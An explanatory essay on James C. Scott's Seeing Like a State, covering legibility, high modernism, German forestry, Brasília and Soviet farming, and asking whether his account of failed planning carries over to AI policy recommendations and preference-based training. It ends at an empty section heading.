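# James C. Scott's explanation of failed state planning, and whether it applies to AI recommendations

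## What Scott set out to explain

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is a study of government schemes that were meant to improve people's lives but ruined many of them. Scott was an American political scientist who taught at Yale University and directed its Agrarian Studies Program. His earlier book *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) drew on fieldwork in a Malaysian village and became a standard work on peasant resistance. He died in July 2024, aged 87, according to Political Science Now's *Renowned Sterling Professor Emeritus of Political Science James C. Scott Dies*.

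The schemes that troubled Scott most were the collectivization of Soviet farming, China's Great Leap Forward (a campaign to collectivize the countryside and industrialize at speed, which ended in famine) and the forced movement of rural people into planned villages in Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia. He also included many milder failures, among them huge farm projects and the planned cities of Brasília and Chandigarh. Scott thought it sadly easy to understand how ethnic or religious violence destroys lives, but much harder to understand how people who wanted to help could do so much damage. This pattern can be called *confident reformist failure*, meaning serious harm by reformers who sincerely meant to improve lives and were sure they were right.

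Scott originally wanted to explain why states always seem to be at odds with people who move around, such as nomads, vagrants, runaway slaves and hill farmers who clear new plots every few years. Governments kept trying to settle these people and mostly failed. Scott came to see these efforts as attempts to make a society *legible*. Legibility is the degree to which an authority can record, count and compare people, land or conduct in standard categories. Premodern rulers did not know how many subjects they had, what those subjects owned or what their fields yielded, so their interventions were often crude. Permanent surnames, land registers, standard weights and a national language all made society more legible to the state. Planting a single species in straight rows did the same for the German forests that open the book.

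### Four conditions for a disaster

Scott traces the worst episodes to a combination of four conditions, of which legibility is by far the most ordinary. The records that help a state relieve the poor or fight an epidemic would work equally well for rounding up a minority. For Scott, legibility gives a state the capacity to intervene on a large scale, since a state can hardly reorganize what it cannot see.

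The *desire* to reorganize comes from what Scott calls *high modernism*, an uncritical faith that scientific and technical planning can redesign society comprehensively. He distinguishes this faith from science itself because high modernists, he says, claimed the authority of science without its skepticism. They also tended to judge a city or a farm by whether it looked geometrically neat. Engineers, architects and planners on both the left and the right held this faith. It also suited officials, who gained from large dams, large farms and centralized transport. It typically produces a *uniform plan*, one design for many places or people with little local variation.

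An authoritarian state, willing and able to use its full coercive power, supplies the *determination*. War, revolution, economic depression and struggles for national liberation tend to produce such states, because these crises encourage rulers to seize emergency powers and often discredit the previous regime. The remaining condition is a *civil society* too weak to resist, which gives the planner what Scott calls "the leveled social terrain on which to build". Civil society means the associations, press, courts, unions, churches and informal networks through which people can object to the state.

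"All four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster," Scott writes, though he does not say that together they guarantee one. Where one is missing, the outcome should be milder. He thinks high modernism in a parliamentary country, where planners have to negotiate with organized citizens, could even "spur reform". His claim would fail if a full-fledged disaster happened in a country with a working press, free elections and independent courts. But Scott offers no measure of "full-fledged", so a defender can always reply that the case was not bad enough to count.

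Scott also shortens the list to three entries in his third chapter, where he merges administrative ordering with high modernism. He describes authoritarian power and weak civil society as closely linked, because the wars and revolutions that bring authoritarian rulers to power also break up the groups that might oppose them. Since the two conditions arise together, history may show that the pair is deadly without showing how much each contributes. This matters to anyone who hopes to prevent disasters by removing only one.

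### Why the plans failed

These four conditions do not explain why the plans failed, since a ruler with all four in place could, in principle, impose a good plan. Scott acknowledges this after setting out the conditions, and calls explaining the failures his "second purpose". His explanation is a separate claim about knowledge. He argues that any formal order depends on informal practice that it cannot create or maintain by itself, and that a plan fails to the degree that it ignores or suppresses that practice.

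He illustrates the point with the work-to-rule strike, in which workers stay at their posts and do exactly what the rule book requires. Production slows drastically because the rule book never contained everything the job needs, and the workers had been making up the difference by improvising. Scott calls the skill they had been using *mētis*, a Greek word usually translated as "cunning". In plainer English it is *practical knowledge*, the skill and judgment that people gain through long practice in a particular place or task and that are hard to write down as rules.

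Scott's real-world case is the long dispute at Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, where workers went back to the engineers' official procedures and dropped the quicker methods they had worked out themselves. Their union, the United Auto Workers, had no contract with the company from 1991 to 1998, and for part of that time this tactic, called work-to-rule, was official union policy. *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production* (Mas, 2007) later measured the dispute's effect on the machines, using auction records for more than 48,000 pieces of used equipment. Machines that Caterpillar built in the United States during the dispute sold for about 5 percent less than equipment from other plants and periods. Appraisers also rated them lower, and owners resold them more often. Mas estimates the loss from the lower quality at $400 million or more.

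These figures are consistent with Scott's point, but they don't separate the effect he describes from other causes. The same years saw two strikes, and during the second Caterpillar ran its plants with office staff, temporary workers, new hires and union members who had crossed the picket line. Angry workers may also have simply tried less hard, which is different from following bad instructions faithfully. Caterpillar's sales still rose in 1994 and 1995, through the second strike, and Mas thinks the company's savings on labor most likely exceeded its losses from poor quality. The most telling detail is that some of the damage surfaced only years later in the resale market, where a manager watching current sales and earnings would not have looked.

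Scott calls the dependence of formal order on informal practice a truism. It holds for well-run factories and cities as much as for collective farms, so it cannot by itself distinguish plans that will fail from plans that will work. How much room a plan leaves for practical knowledge, and whether it destroys the knowledge it needs, could distinguish them. The four conditions affect how much harm a bad plan does. Most of the vast schemes of Le Corbusier, the Swiss-born architect whom Scott treats as the embodiment of high-modernist city planning, harmed nobody because few authorities had the money or the resolve to build them. But if the police enforce such a plan and nobody is in a position to complain, it can continue for years after the people living under it know that it has failed.

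### What Scott does not argue

Scott criticizes planners who treat formal knowledge as the only kind and shut out the rest. He does not make a blanket case against planning, high modernism or the state, though readers have often taken his argument to be more sweeping than it is. Where a state does not override its subjects' objections in the service of a utopian plan, he takes the moderate position that the benefits of each intervention should be weighed against its drawbacks.

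Scott admits that his portrait of the high modernists is in one respect "grossly unfair". Doctors and public-health engineers had new knowledge that could save millions of lives, but popular prejudice and entrenched interests often stood in their way. This is an important concession, because if the experts were sometimes right and their opponents wrong, local resistance is not in itself evidence of a bad plan.

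Scott does not romanticize village life either. He grants in the book's introduction that practical knowledge is often inseparable from domination and exclusion. In 2010, *Cato Unbound*, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, devoted an issue to the book. In his contribution, *Some Replies*, Scott wrote that he does not defend every local practice, and that legibility is a capacity whose moral worth depends on the purpose it serves.

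The book drew libertarian interest because it reminded many admirers of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that market prices let those people coordinate without anyone gathering it. Scott had rejected the comparison in advance. He wrote that large-scale capitalism standardizes and simplifies as much as the state does, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay".

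Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, traces Scott's disagreement with Hayek to what prices leave out. Hayek admired prices because they reduce the economy to a few figures that a producer can watch as an engineer watches dials. On Reamer's reading of Scott, prices are another form of legibility and carry the usual risks. A shopper cannot tell from the price of supermarket eggs, for example, how the farmer treated the hens. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in a letter printed in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, contrasted Hayek's planner, who fails for lack of information, with Scott's, who tries to remake society so that it is simple enough to read, and often succeeds. Both points extend Scott's explanation beyond governments to any organization that acts on a complicated world through a few standard measures and has the means to make the world fit them.

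### From planners to AI recommendations

Language models can already do part of the work of a planning office. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four uses in policymaking: collecting material, interpreting it, combining it into an overall picture and drafting text. Drafting an option is close to recommending one. The hard case is a system that recommends a *value-laden intervention*, a policy whose merit depends on both facts and disputed judgments of what is good or fair.

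Housing for homeless people in Los Angeles is an example. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied. Researchers have proposed AI methods for deciding who should get such scarce help. Suppose a system recommends ending caseworkers' discretion and giving each vacant unit to the applicant with the best predicted chance of staying housed. The accuracy of the prediction is a question of fact, but decent people disagree about whether it is fair to house a likely success before someone in greater danger on the street. The predicted chance is also a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what one cares about, which here is presumably a better life for homeless people.

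A supervisor would have trouble finding anything to check this recommendation against. *Street-Level AI* (2025) reports a test in which off-the-shelf language models ranked homeless people for help. The models were inconsistent when they lacked explicit information about risk. Their rankings had almost no correlation with the official scoring systems, and sometimes a negative one, and they poorly predicted who actually received help. The inconsistency is clearly a fault, but the disagreement with official scores is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the models may have relied on superficial patterns and missed the tacit expertise of frontline staff, which is a reasonable interpretation for those models. But an official score is also a contested judgment about who should come first, and a wiser system would presumably disagree with it sometimes.

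The supervisor has to judge whether a surprising recommendation is a sound moral correction to accepted practice or a confident mistake. This is hard because either would contradict received opinion, and either could come with fluent reasons. Waiting for results does not help much with a large intervention, because people will have lived through it by then and may still dispute what counts as a good result. Good intentions do not show that a recommendation is sound, since many of the planners whose failures Scott describes had them.

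A supervisor can inspect the proposal before anyone acts on it, asking how heavily it relies on standard categories, how much doubt it allows for, who would enforce it, who could stop it, and what room it leaves for people who know the place. These questions come from Scott's four conditions and his claim about practical knowledge. In the Los Angeles example, a supervisor who asked them would immediately notice the plan to end discretion, because caseworkers use much of their practical knowledge when they make discretionary decisions.

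Relying on such questions assumes *transfer*, meaning that a feature which explains failures of state planning also explains or predicts failures of AI recommendations. Scott's book is about states and does not establish this. A system that only recommends cannot enforce its advice, so whoever adopts the advice must supply the force. The features may sort badly even among human schemes. A supervisor who rejected every sweeping and uniform proposal would have rejected equal citizenship, which revolutionary France applied to the whole country in place of the privileges of the medieval estates. In his 2010 replies, Scott calls this "surely a great emancipation", though it also made conscription for Napoleon's wars possible.

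## How simplification makes large schemes possible and distorts them

Every working government meets the first of Scott's conditions to some degree. No official can see all of a forest or province, so officials work from summaries, and making and using a summary takes six steps. An authority has a purpose, which for most of history was revenue. Its officials choose categories that serve the purpose, measure things in those categories and record the results. They then act on the record from a distance. Finally, they change the world to fit the record, because a tidy world is easier to count and manage. Scott emphasizes this last step most, because it can destroy what the early steps only left out.

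### The German forest

Scott's model case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Crown officials cared mainly about one number, the revenue a forest's timber could yield in a year. Peasants used the same trees for fodder, thatch, bedding, hop poles, medicine and tanning bark, but the accounts included none of these uses.

The officials also had good reason to fear running out of wood. Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a Saxon administrator who published a forestry manual in 1713, warned that many provinces of Europe would see their great forests "logged over and made thin" (quoted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization). By the late eighteenth century, a shortage seemed close enough that German states ran competitions for more efficient stoves.

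Foresters had traditionally divided a forest into as many equal plots as its trees took years to grow, and cut one plot a year. But equal plots held unequal amounts of wood, so income was hard to predict. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead had assistants count the trees in a surveyed sample plot. They walked abreast with boxes of colored nails and tagged each tree with the color for one of five size classes. Each man started with a known number of nails, so the nails left over gave the count. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, treating the trunk as a cone, and checked their results against real trees. With the resulting tables, a forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest from his office.

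The tables worked best for trees that resembled the standard tree, so foresters set out to grow such trees. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted whole tracts at once in straight rows. Old forests that were about three-quarters broadleaf gave way to Norway spruce and Scots pine. The new forests were a great success by the foresters' own standard. They reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on the land and let crews with little training work by following a few written rules. Peasants immediately lost grazing, food and medicines, which the foresters had never included in their calculations.

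The foresters' own trouble came later, since a crop of spruce can take eighty years to mature. The first crop grew very well, which Scott attributes to soil built up by the old mixed forest. The second grew worse. He quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent after two or three generations of pure spruce. Storms could flatten whole stands of same-age trees, and insects that specialized in spruce multiplied. Foresters responded by putting up nesting boxes for birds and bringing in ant colonies, but they went on planting spruce.

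### What the growth records show

Scott calls this history a parable, so it does not have to be typical. But he also makes a factual claim, that the second generation declined, and this is only partly true.

The worry goes back to a 1923 report on sickly second- and third-generation spruce in Saxony. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* (1997), concluded that much of the problem came from planting spruce on sites that did not suit it. According to FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, later investigations did not confirm an extensive decline. These two reviews draw on much the same research, so they are hardly independent.

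*Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence. It analyzes 36 spruce and 22 beech plots with records going back to the 1870s, all pure stands of a single age, the kind of forest Scott describes. Spruce stands were adding about 10 percent more wood a year in 2000 than stands of the same age in 1960, and beech stands about 30 percent more. The paper attributes this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, with extra nitrogen from the air probably helping. The foresters' tables did go out of date, but in the opposite direction from Scott's story, since growth and standing stock after 1960 were 50 to 100 percent above the range in the tables.

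These figures do not rule out a loss of soil fertility, because warmth and nitrogen could have increased growth by more than the loss reduced it. The researchers also left out plots that storms or bark beetles had damaged, so their data cannot be used to test Scott's other claim, that a uniform forest is fragile.

Recent events somewhat support Scott's claim that simplified forests are fragile. *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends* (2023) reports that growth is still above historic levels but that severe droughts increasingly interrupt it. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's spruce stocks fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, and forecasts that they will be half their present level from 2050. But pine stocks grew over the same ten years, even though foresters had planted pine in uniform stands too. Climate change seems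 to have hit spruce much harder than pine, so the choice of species was a problem as well as uniformity. A mixed forest would still have spread the risk.

Plantations elsewhere suggest that the tables' main omission was the organic matter that feeds the soil. In South Australia, second crops of radiata pine grew about 30 percent less than first crops. FAO puts this down mainly to weeds and to the burning of branches and litter that would have fed the soil. Growth of Chinese fir fell about 10 percent between the first and second crops and up to 40 percent more by the third, in plantations where people commonly stripped the site of all organic matter. But in Swaziland, where foresters left the debris on the ground, most of a 62,000-hectare pine monoculture has shown no decline over three crops.

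So planting a single species does not by itself wear out the soil, but ignoring twigs and litter can, which supports Scott's point about what narrow records miss. More technical knowledge can correct such mistakes, however. South Australian foresters found the cause by experiment, changed their methods and now grow better pine than in the first crop.

In *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, the historians Hölzl and Oosthoek agree with Scott that forestry was partly a way of gaining control over land and people, but they also describe a recovery that he says little about. Forest cover in much of northern Europe shrank until about the time modern forestry arrived and then grew again, and this happened early in the German states. Industrialization came at roughly the same time, so forestry doesn't explain all of the recovery. Hölzl and Oosthoek add that Germany's forests never had a central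 administration, except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany. In German forestry, Scott's opening example, legibility therefore changed a landscape without all the conditions he requires for a disaster, and the results were mixed.

### The map that made the owners

People are harder to simplify than trees because they have their own rules. Scott illustrates this with an imaginary village, assembled from real practices in Southeast Asia. Families have the right to farm certain plots in the main season, and the village redistributes the plots every seven years according to family size. After the harvest, anyone may graze animals on the fields. When a storm fells a tree, the trunk belongs to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbors, and the twigs and leaves to any poorer villager who carries them off.

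A tax office cannot easily record any of this. Its usual tool is a *cadastral map*, a survey of all landholdings that links each numbered plot to an owner who owes the tax. The map records one owner per plot and omits the neighbors' claims to branches. States usually made the single owner a legal fact, enforced by courts and police, rather than drawing a better map. The other claims lost their legal standing, so the record could create the property system it appeared to describe.

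In British India, the officials who fixed the land tax made the people who paid it full owners, with rights to sell and bequeath that nobody had held before. Millions of cultivators and laborers lost their customary access to the land. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks who understood the French paperwork sometimes became landlords of whole villages, whose inhabitants had cleared land they thought was free.

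The map also goes out of date, because it shows the fields as they were on the day of the survey. The tax is usually based on an average yield that few farmers get in any given year. Scott links many rural tax revolts to the mismatch between a fixed tax demand and a harvest that varied. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly averaged people's income, as if they earned it at a steady rate.

Villagers could sometimes comply with a scheme on paper without changing how they farmed. Before the First World War, Russian reformers wanted to replace each household's ten or fifteen scattered strips of land with one compact farm. The strips gave each family land in every kind of soil. Some peasants registered the new farms but kept plowing the old strips.

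In Napoleon's time, a French deputy named Lalouette proposed that the state write down the local rules. Practices differed from farm to farm, so somebody would have had to choose which version became law, and local notables were well placed to get their own version chosen. The plan also threatened officials who wanted one property system for the whole country, and it never passed. A fuller record would have preserved more of village life, but somebody would still have had to decide what went into it.

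### When people respond to the measure

Taxpayers, unlike the trees a forester counts, change their behavior in response to being measured. In the 1790s France began taxing houses by their number of doors and windows, on the sensible theory that bigger houses have more of them and that an assessor could count them from the street. Peasants then built and renovated houses with as few openings as possible. The state could recover its revenue by raising the rate, but Scott says the harm to rural health lasted for more than a century.

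The mechanism applies to any measure M that stands in for a goal G. Suppose M = G + E, where E is everything else that affects the measure. Before anything depends on M, E may be small or random, and M is a good guide to G. Once a tax or a reward depends on M, people look for the easiest way to change M, which is often to change E rather than G. The higher the stakes an authority attaches to M, the more of the variation in M comes from E, and the worse M becomes as a guide to G. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

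Powerful people can exploit a measure at least as easily as peasants can. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research center at Columbia University, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe nineteenth-century Chicago's grain trade. Broad quality grades let buyers trade wheat without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators bought low-grade wheat from farmers, mixed in just enough good wheat to reach a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers could tell that they were losing money but struggled to explain how the owners were using a technical-looking grading system to cheat them.

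The essay also gives an example from inside China's government, where leaders have judged provincial officials partly on economic growth and the officials have learned to adjust the statistics. Under Mao, provinces reported inflated harvests, the central government took grain based on those reports, and more than 30 million people starved. The central planners had a record that covered the whole country, but it was false because they used it to judge the officials who supplied the figures.

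### What legibility buys

States that knew less about their subjects were not gentler. Seventeenth-century France had so little information about its subjects' wealth that no community paid more than a third of its assessment for the main land tax. The crown made up the shortfall by forcing loans, selling offices and quartering soldiers in towns, which often ruined the towns. After 1914, Russia's wartime government requisitioned grain and animals without knowing what a fair share would be, so it bankrupted some farmers while others hoarded. A good land register would have helped the people who paid too much.

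Cross-country research supports this. The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured legibility by the accuracy of ages in national censuses. Where a state knows little about its people, reported ages tend to cluster at round numbers such as 30 and 40. Lee and Zhang found that states with more accurate census ages also tended to have more capacity to govern. Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya used historical cadastral records in a similar way and found that countries that had strong land records before they became democracies tend to provide better public goods today.

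Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a capable state can also afford better surveyors. Scott notes that France under Napoleon had its map long before England did, partly because English lawyers made their living from local confusion and blocked a map there. Whatever made a state strong enough to finish a survey may also have helped it build schools. Still, these findings would be surprising if records mainly did harm. A supervisor who treated standard categories alone as a warning sign would flag nearly every competent public program.

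### Sorting people by machine

Machine learning also sorts people for a purpose. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, compare it with the bureaucracies that Scott studied and call its use to organize social, economic and political life *high-tech modernism*. A bureaucracy puts people in a few broad classes that officials define in advance, while a learning algorithm can put them in thousands of narrow ones and move them as new data arrive. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups. Farrell and Fourcade accept that this discards much less information than bureaucratic classification did, so the complaint that crude categories erase the differences between people does not apply very well to machine learning.

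They warn that people cannot see the categories they are sorted into. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used race, sex and marital status, or refused loans to whole neighborhoods, and anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern and organize against it. Individual credit scores replaced these rules and ended the open discrimination, but they also left borrowers without a visible pattern to organize against. Some lenders now even use the average charge of an applicant's phone battery. People can argue with a category only if they know they are in it, as French peasants knew they were taxed on their windows.

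Farrell and Shalizi apply the same thinking to language models. They call AI a *social technology*, meaning a systematic way of organizing relations among people, like markets and bureaucracies. All three compress a complicated reality into something people can handle, and lose information in the process. They argue that a model trained to do well on average will do worse in rare situations, and may give no sign that a situation is rare. A human official who meets a strange case can use it to rethink what the rule is for, but an algorithm may be too confident in applying the boundary it has already learned.

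This argument fits fixed classifiers best and is weaker for language models, which can respond with a follow-up question or flag a case as unusual. A better model can also improve on both common and rare cases, even if models at a given level of skill must trade one off against the other. Officials handle rare cases badly too, especially when they are busy. Finding out how much worse a particular model does on unusual people requires testing it on them.

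Farrell and Shalizi's point about conflicting goals is harder to answer by making systems more capable. In the 1930s the Works Progress Administration, an American jobs program, had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against spending that would revive the economy. Better data could show what each choice would achieve, but not how much of one goal to give up for the other. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, "you can't optimize a trade-off." A system that returns one best answer already has a decision about the trade-off built into it, perhaps in the choice of what to count.

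A supervisor of a language model also has less to inspect than a critic of the German foresters had. A reader could see from the headings of a forester's table that it had no column for litter or grazing. A language model's internal summaries have no such headings. Researchers can interpret parts of them, but nobody can yet list everything a model leaves out.

### Moral judgments as ratings

Models learn many of their moral preferences from a record of this kind. In a common method, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a second model that gives every answer a score, r, so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Then they train the original model to produce answers with high scores. These steps are close to the foresters'. Developers start with a purpose (an acceptable assistant), choose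 a category ("better"), measure it (by having people choose between two answers) and record the results (as scores). Training then changes the model to fit the record.

Suppose developers put the Los Angeles housing question to raters. Sixty percent prefer the answer that favors the person in greatest danger, and 40 percent prefer the one that favors the person most likely to stay housed. The formula gives a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' scores. The gap would be the same whether every rater found the choice nearly a toss-up or two camps with firm convictions split 60 to 40. The scores also leave out the raters' reasons, what they knew about homelessness, and whether they wanted to reject both answers. Training then pushes the model toward the majority's choice.

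The proxy problem arises here too, because raters reward what persuades them, and an answer that flatters them or sounds certain can outscore a better one. Developers also train models on written principles, which include some of the reasons that a rater's choice alone leaves out. But a person or another model still has to judge whether an answer fits the principles, and that judgment often also becomes a score.

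This limits how much a supervisor can learn about a surprising recommendation from approval in training. If most raters share a moral error, an answer that soundly corrects it will probably score badly, while a confident answer that repeats it will score well. A high score is good evidence that an answer resembles what raters liked, but when the raters may be wrong, it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

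### The case for readable context

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, think language models could prevent much of this loss. They start from a distinction, made famous by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, between *thin* description, which gives the bare facts or numbers, and *thick* description, which adds the context that gives them meaning. Their example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous seas to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of the exchanges would make the trade look pointless because it would omit the standing the objects gave their owners.

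Large institutions have relied on thin descriptions because only people could read thick ones, and people are slow and expensive. A hospital therefore tracks readmissions and length of stay, though its purpose is closer to a patient's whole well-being. Language models can read and write prose in bulk, so in principle an agency could keep a paragraph about each person instead of a code, and could preserve several conflicting interpretations of the same case. If that works, an institution could see many people without reducing them to standard categories, contrary to what Scott assumes.

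Kommers and colleagues argue for this but report no experiment. Their most concrete proposal is for a model to write a coding scheme for each new situation and apply it, while human experts check a sample. Social scientists already use such schemes to turn descriptions into numbers, for instance by scoring signs of rage in a post from 0 to 3. The model would still produce numbers, but the context would shape how it assigns them.

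Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that the idea could go wrong. A model might apply one culture's standards everywhere, in prose so fluent that the standardization is harder to notice than it was in a table. If the method succeeded, a repressive state could use the same rich descriptions to find dissenters. They also concede that making something readable to an institution can change it, as the cadastral map did. Applicants who know that a model will read their life story have a reason to tell it in whatever way is most likely to get them the apartment. A model can also only summarize what someone has told it or written down, which may leave out much of what an experienced caseworker knows.

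Even with a perfect description of each applicant, the housing agency would have to reduce those descriptions to a ranking, because it has one vacant unit and many applicants. Thick descriptions could make the ranking better informed and give a caseworker grounds to challenge it, but people would still disagree about whom to house first.

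## How planners became so confident, and whether AI systems share the fault

Planners with incomplete records can still be cautious. A forester who knows that his tables ignore leaf litter can replant one valley and wait a few decades before clearing the next. The high modernists saw no need to wait, because they assumed that whatever their plans left out was trivial or a relic of the past.

Scott calls this confidence a faith, but it grew out of real achievements. If he had to name where its twentieth-century form began, he would choose Germany in the First World War. The industrialist Walther Rathenau took charge of rationing raw materials there, and the army stayed supplied long after most observers had expected a collapse. Engineers and politicians in several countries concluded that the same methods could raise living standards in peacetime, and Lenin took the German war economy as a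 prototype for a socialist one. But a war economy has one overriding goal, so its success was weak evidence that planners could serve the many goals of peacetime.

### Why failure did not shake it

Le Corbusier shows how the prestige of science can protect a plan from criticism. He wrote that the true despot was the Plan itself, which serene minds had drawn up without regard to voters, existing regulations or the constitution. If a city has one correct design, as he believed, bargaining can only spoil it. On this view, a resident who dislikes the result needs more education, and no complaint can count as evidence against the plan. CIAM, the international congress of modern architects that spread his doctrines, wanted primary schools to teach children the principles of scientific housing.

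Scott finds that the designs were based mostly on taste rather than science. Le Corbusier justified right angles by pointing to machines, yet the airplanes and locomotives he admired had rounded shapes. Straight, level avenues were often ruinously expensive on uneven ground. Stalin's officials found his plan for rebuilding Moscow, which he prepared in six weeks, too radical. He then took out the references to Moscow and published nearly the same design as an ideal city suitable for central Paris, so it can't have contained much knowledge of either place.

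Certainty about the future also makes greater sacrifices seem reasonable. Suppose moving families to a new town causes them 60 units of hardship now and will bring them 100 units of gain later if the scheme works. On a simple reckoning, the move is worthwhile if the gain multiplied by its probability exceeds the hardship. A planner who is certain of success will go ahead, while one who puts the chance at half will expect a gain of only 50 and will not. Scott argues that high modernists barely discounted the future for uncertainty, so they could justify almost any hardship along the way.

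Officials also had an interest in maintaining this faith, since a national plan drawn up in the capital gave them control over every district. Scott speculates that the harder a country was to change, the more its rulers needed a utopian plan to keep from despairing. The people best placed to notice a failure therefore had reasons not to look for one. Self-interest does not make a belief false, though. Doctors, for example, profited from public faith in medicine while medicine improved.

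When the wider society would not cooperate, planners often retreated to a model village, farm or capital. In Malawi, agricultural officers tried to clear one area of everyone except approved "master farmers", who would grow single crops on neat plots. Scott reports that the officers ignored a rush among ordinary farmers to plant tobacco, the change they were trying to force. He accepts that small trials are a rational way to make policy if the method then works elsewhere. But a model site with the best staff, extra money and no uncooperative neighbors may succeed only because of those advantages, and officials can still show it to visitors as proof that the plan works.

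### Brasília

Brazil's new capital was a model of this kind on an enormous scale. Juscelino Kubitschek, president from 1956 to 1961, promised fifty years of progress in five. Lucio Costa won the design competition in 1957 with rough sketches, and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main public buildings. They worked on an empty site nearly 1,000 kilometers from Rio de Janeiro, where the state owned all the land.

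The plan separated homes, offices, shops and traffic. It grouped apartment blocks into *superquadras*, each with about 360 apartments, 1,500 to 2,500 residents, a nursery and an elementary school. Every resident had 25 square meters of green space. Officials of different ranks would live in similar buildings. The planners hoped to avoid the slums, disease and land speculation of older cities.

Scott takes his account of life in Brasília from *The Modernist City* (1989), by the anthropologist James Holston. The planners had abolished the ordinary street, along with the corners and small squares where Brazilians met by chance. Residents said that the city lacked street corners, and the first generation coined a mock disease, *brasilite*, for the feeling of living there. When Holston asked a class of nine-year-olds to draw a home, none drew an apartment block, though most of them lived in one.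 The layout was easy to follow on a map but confusing on foot, because one block looked much like the next.

The planners had also assumed that the 60,000 or more construction workers would finish the job and leave. Many stayed, built houses on land they did not own, and organized to demand services and legal title. They succeeded partly because politicians wanted their votes. By 1980, 75 percent of the population lived in settlements that nobody had planned, and the planned city held less than half of the 557,000 people expected. Scott thinks the planned city depended on the unplanned one, whose residents did necessary work that the plan had made no room for.

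This is good evidence that the plan misjudged who would live in Brasília and how they would want to use it, but weaker evidence that residents were worse off than they would have been elsewhere. Holston relied on interviews and observation, and the geographer Alan Gilbert complained in a 1991 review that the sections on segregation had too little hard data. Many of Holston's informants compared Brasília with Rio or São Paulo. A laborer from a poor rural district would have made a different comparison, and the workers did fight to stay.

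The city's later record is also mixed. The Federal District around Brasília, which had 2.8 million people at the 2022 census, has the highest average income of any Brazilian state but is also among the most unequal. Income is a poor test of the architecture, because the federal government pays many of the salaries and would have paid them whatever the city's design. Modernist housing doesn't always disappoint its residents. Le Corbusier's large apartment building in Marseille is still popular, and nearly four in five residents of Singapore lived in public housing in 2020, much of it in high-rise blocks. Brasília was unusual in combining such blocks with a ban on the mixed, busy places around them.

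### Jacobs on two kinds of order

Jane Jacobs, a writer and activist who fought road and housing schemes in New York, explained why those busy places matter. Her *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) attacked the planning doctrines of the time. She argued that planners were wrong to infer from regular buildings that a city would work well. Things that work well can look disorderly. The inside of an airplane engine looks chaotic to anyone who does not know what the parts do, and an army looks tidier on parade than in battle, where it does its job.

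Jacobs's best example of working order is a safe street. Shops and bars mixed among apartments bring people past at all hours. Shopkeepers watch the sidewalk because their living depends on it, and residents watch from their windows because something is usually happening. Most of these people barely know one another, but they can tell when something is wrong. Jacobs once looked down and saw a man trying to coax a young girl to go with him. Before Jacobs could decide whether to go down, the butcher's wife, the deli owner, a fruit vendor, a laundryman and two customers from a bar had come out to watch. A planner who moved the shops to a separate zone to make the street neater would also have removed people who kept it safe.

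Jacobs generalized from a few neighborhoods that she knew or admired, and watchful neighbors can make life unpleasant for anyone who doesn't fit in. Her point about appearances still holds, since it requires only that a tidy plan doesn't guarantee a working street. Some three decades later, Scott says, many of her views had become working assumptions of city planners. Planners could therefore lose their high-modernist confidence, at least where a critic was free to publish and organize. Jacobs came from outside the profession, though, and Scott thinks it almost inconceivable that an insider could have written her book.

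### A wheat farm planned in Chicago

In December 1928 three Americans, M. L. Wilson, Harold Ware and Guy Riggin, spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a Soviet wheat farm of about 500,000 acres. They decided on the layout, labor force, machinery, crop rotations and work schedule. Wilson, who headed the agricultural economics department at Montana's state college, told a friend it would be the largest mechanized wheat farm in the world.

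They already had a discouraging precedent in Wilson's state. In 1918 Thomas Campbell founded a 95,000-acre wheat farm in Montana with $2 million that the financier J. P. Morgan helped raise. Campbell believed that farming was about 90 percent engineering. He chose flat, unbroken land and hardy crops that needed little care, which gave industrial methods their best chance. Drought struck in the second year, the government ended its price support in the third, and Morgan lost $1 million. The farm struggled on until Campbell died in 1966, and Scott says it never showed that industrial farms were more efficient or profitable than family farms. Soviet visitors admired it anyway and offered Campbell a million acres to repeat it.

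The Soviet farm, called Verblud, opened near Rostov-on-Don with 375,000 acres for wheat. It grew a lot of wheat in its early years but failed completely as a business. Scott follows the historian Deborah Fitzgerald, who observed that the planners had designed the farm for a place that obeyed the laws of physics and chemistry but did not match any real location. Americans valued the Soviet Union as a testing ground because farmers at home would have objected to such experiments.

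Scott says little about why Verblud failed, and he puts most of the causes under "context", which includes soil, weather, roads, politics, machinery and the workers' skills. That category is broad enough to fit almost any failure, so the case does not show that local ignorance did more damage than, for example, bad state management. The planners' confidence is easier to document. After seeing a smaller version lose money on nearly ideal land, they planned one about five times as large.

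### How often AI models guess

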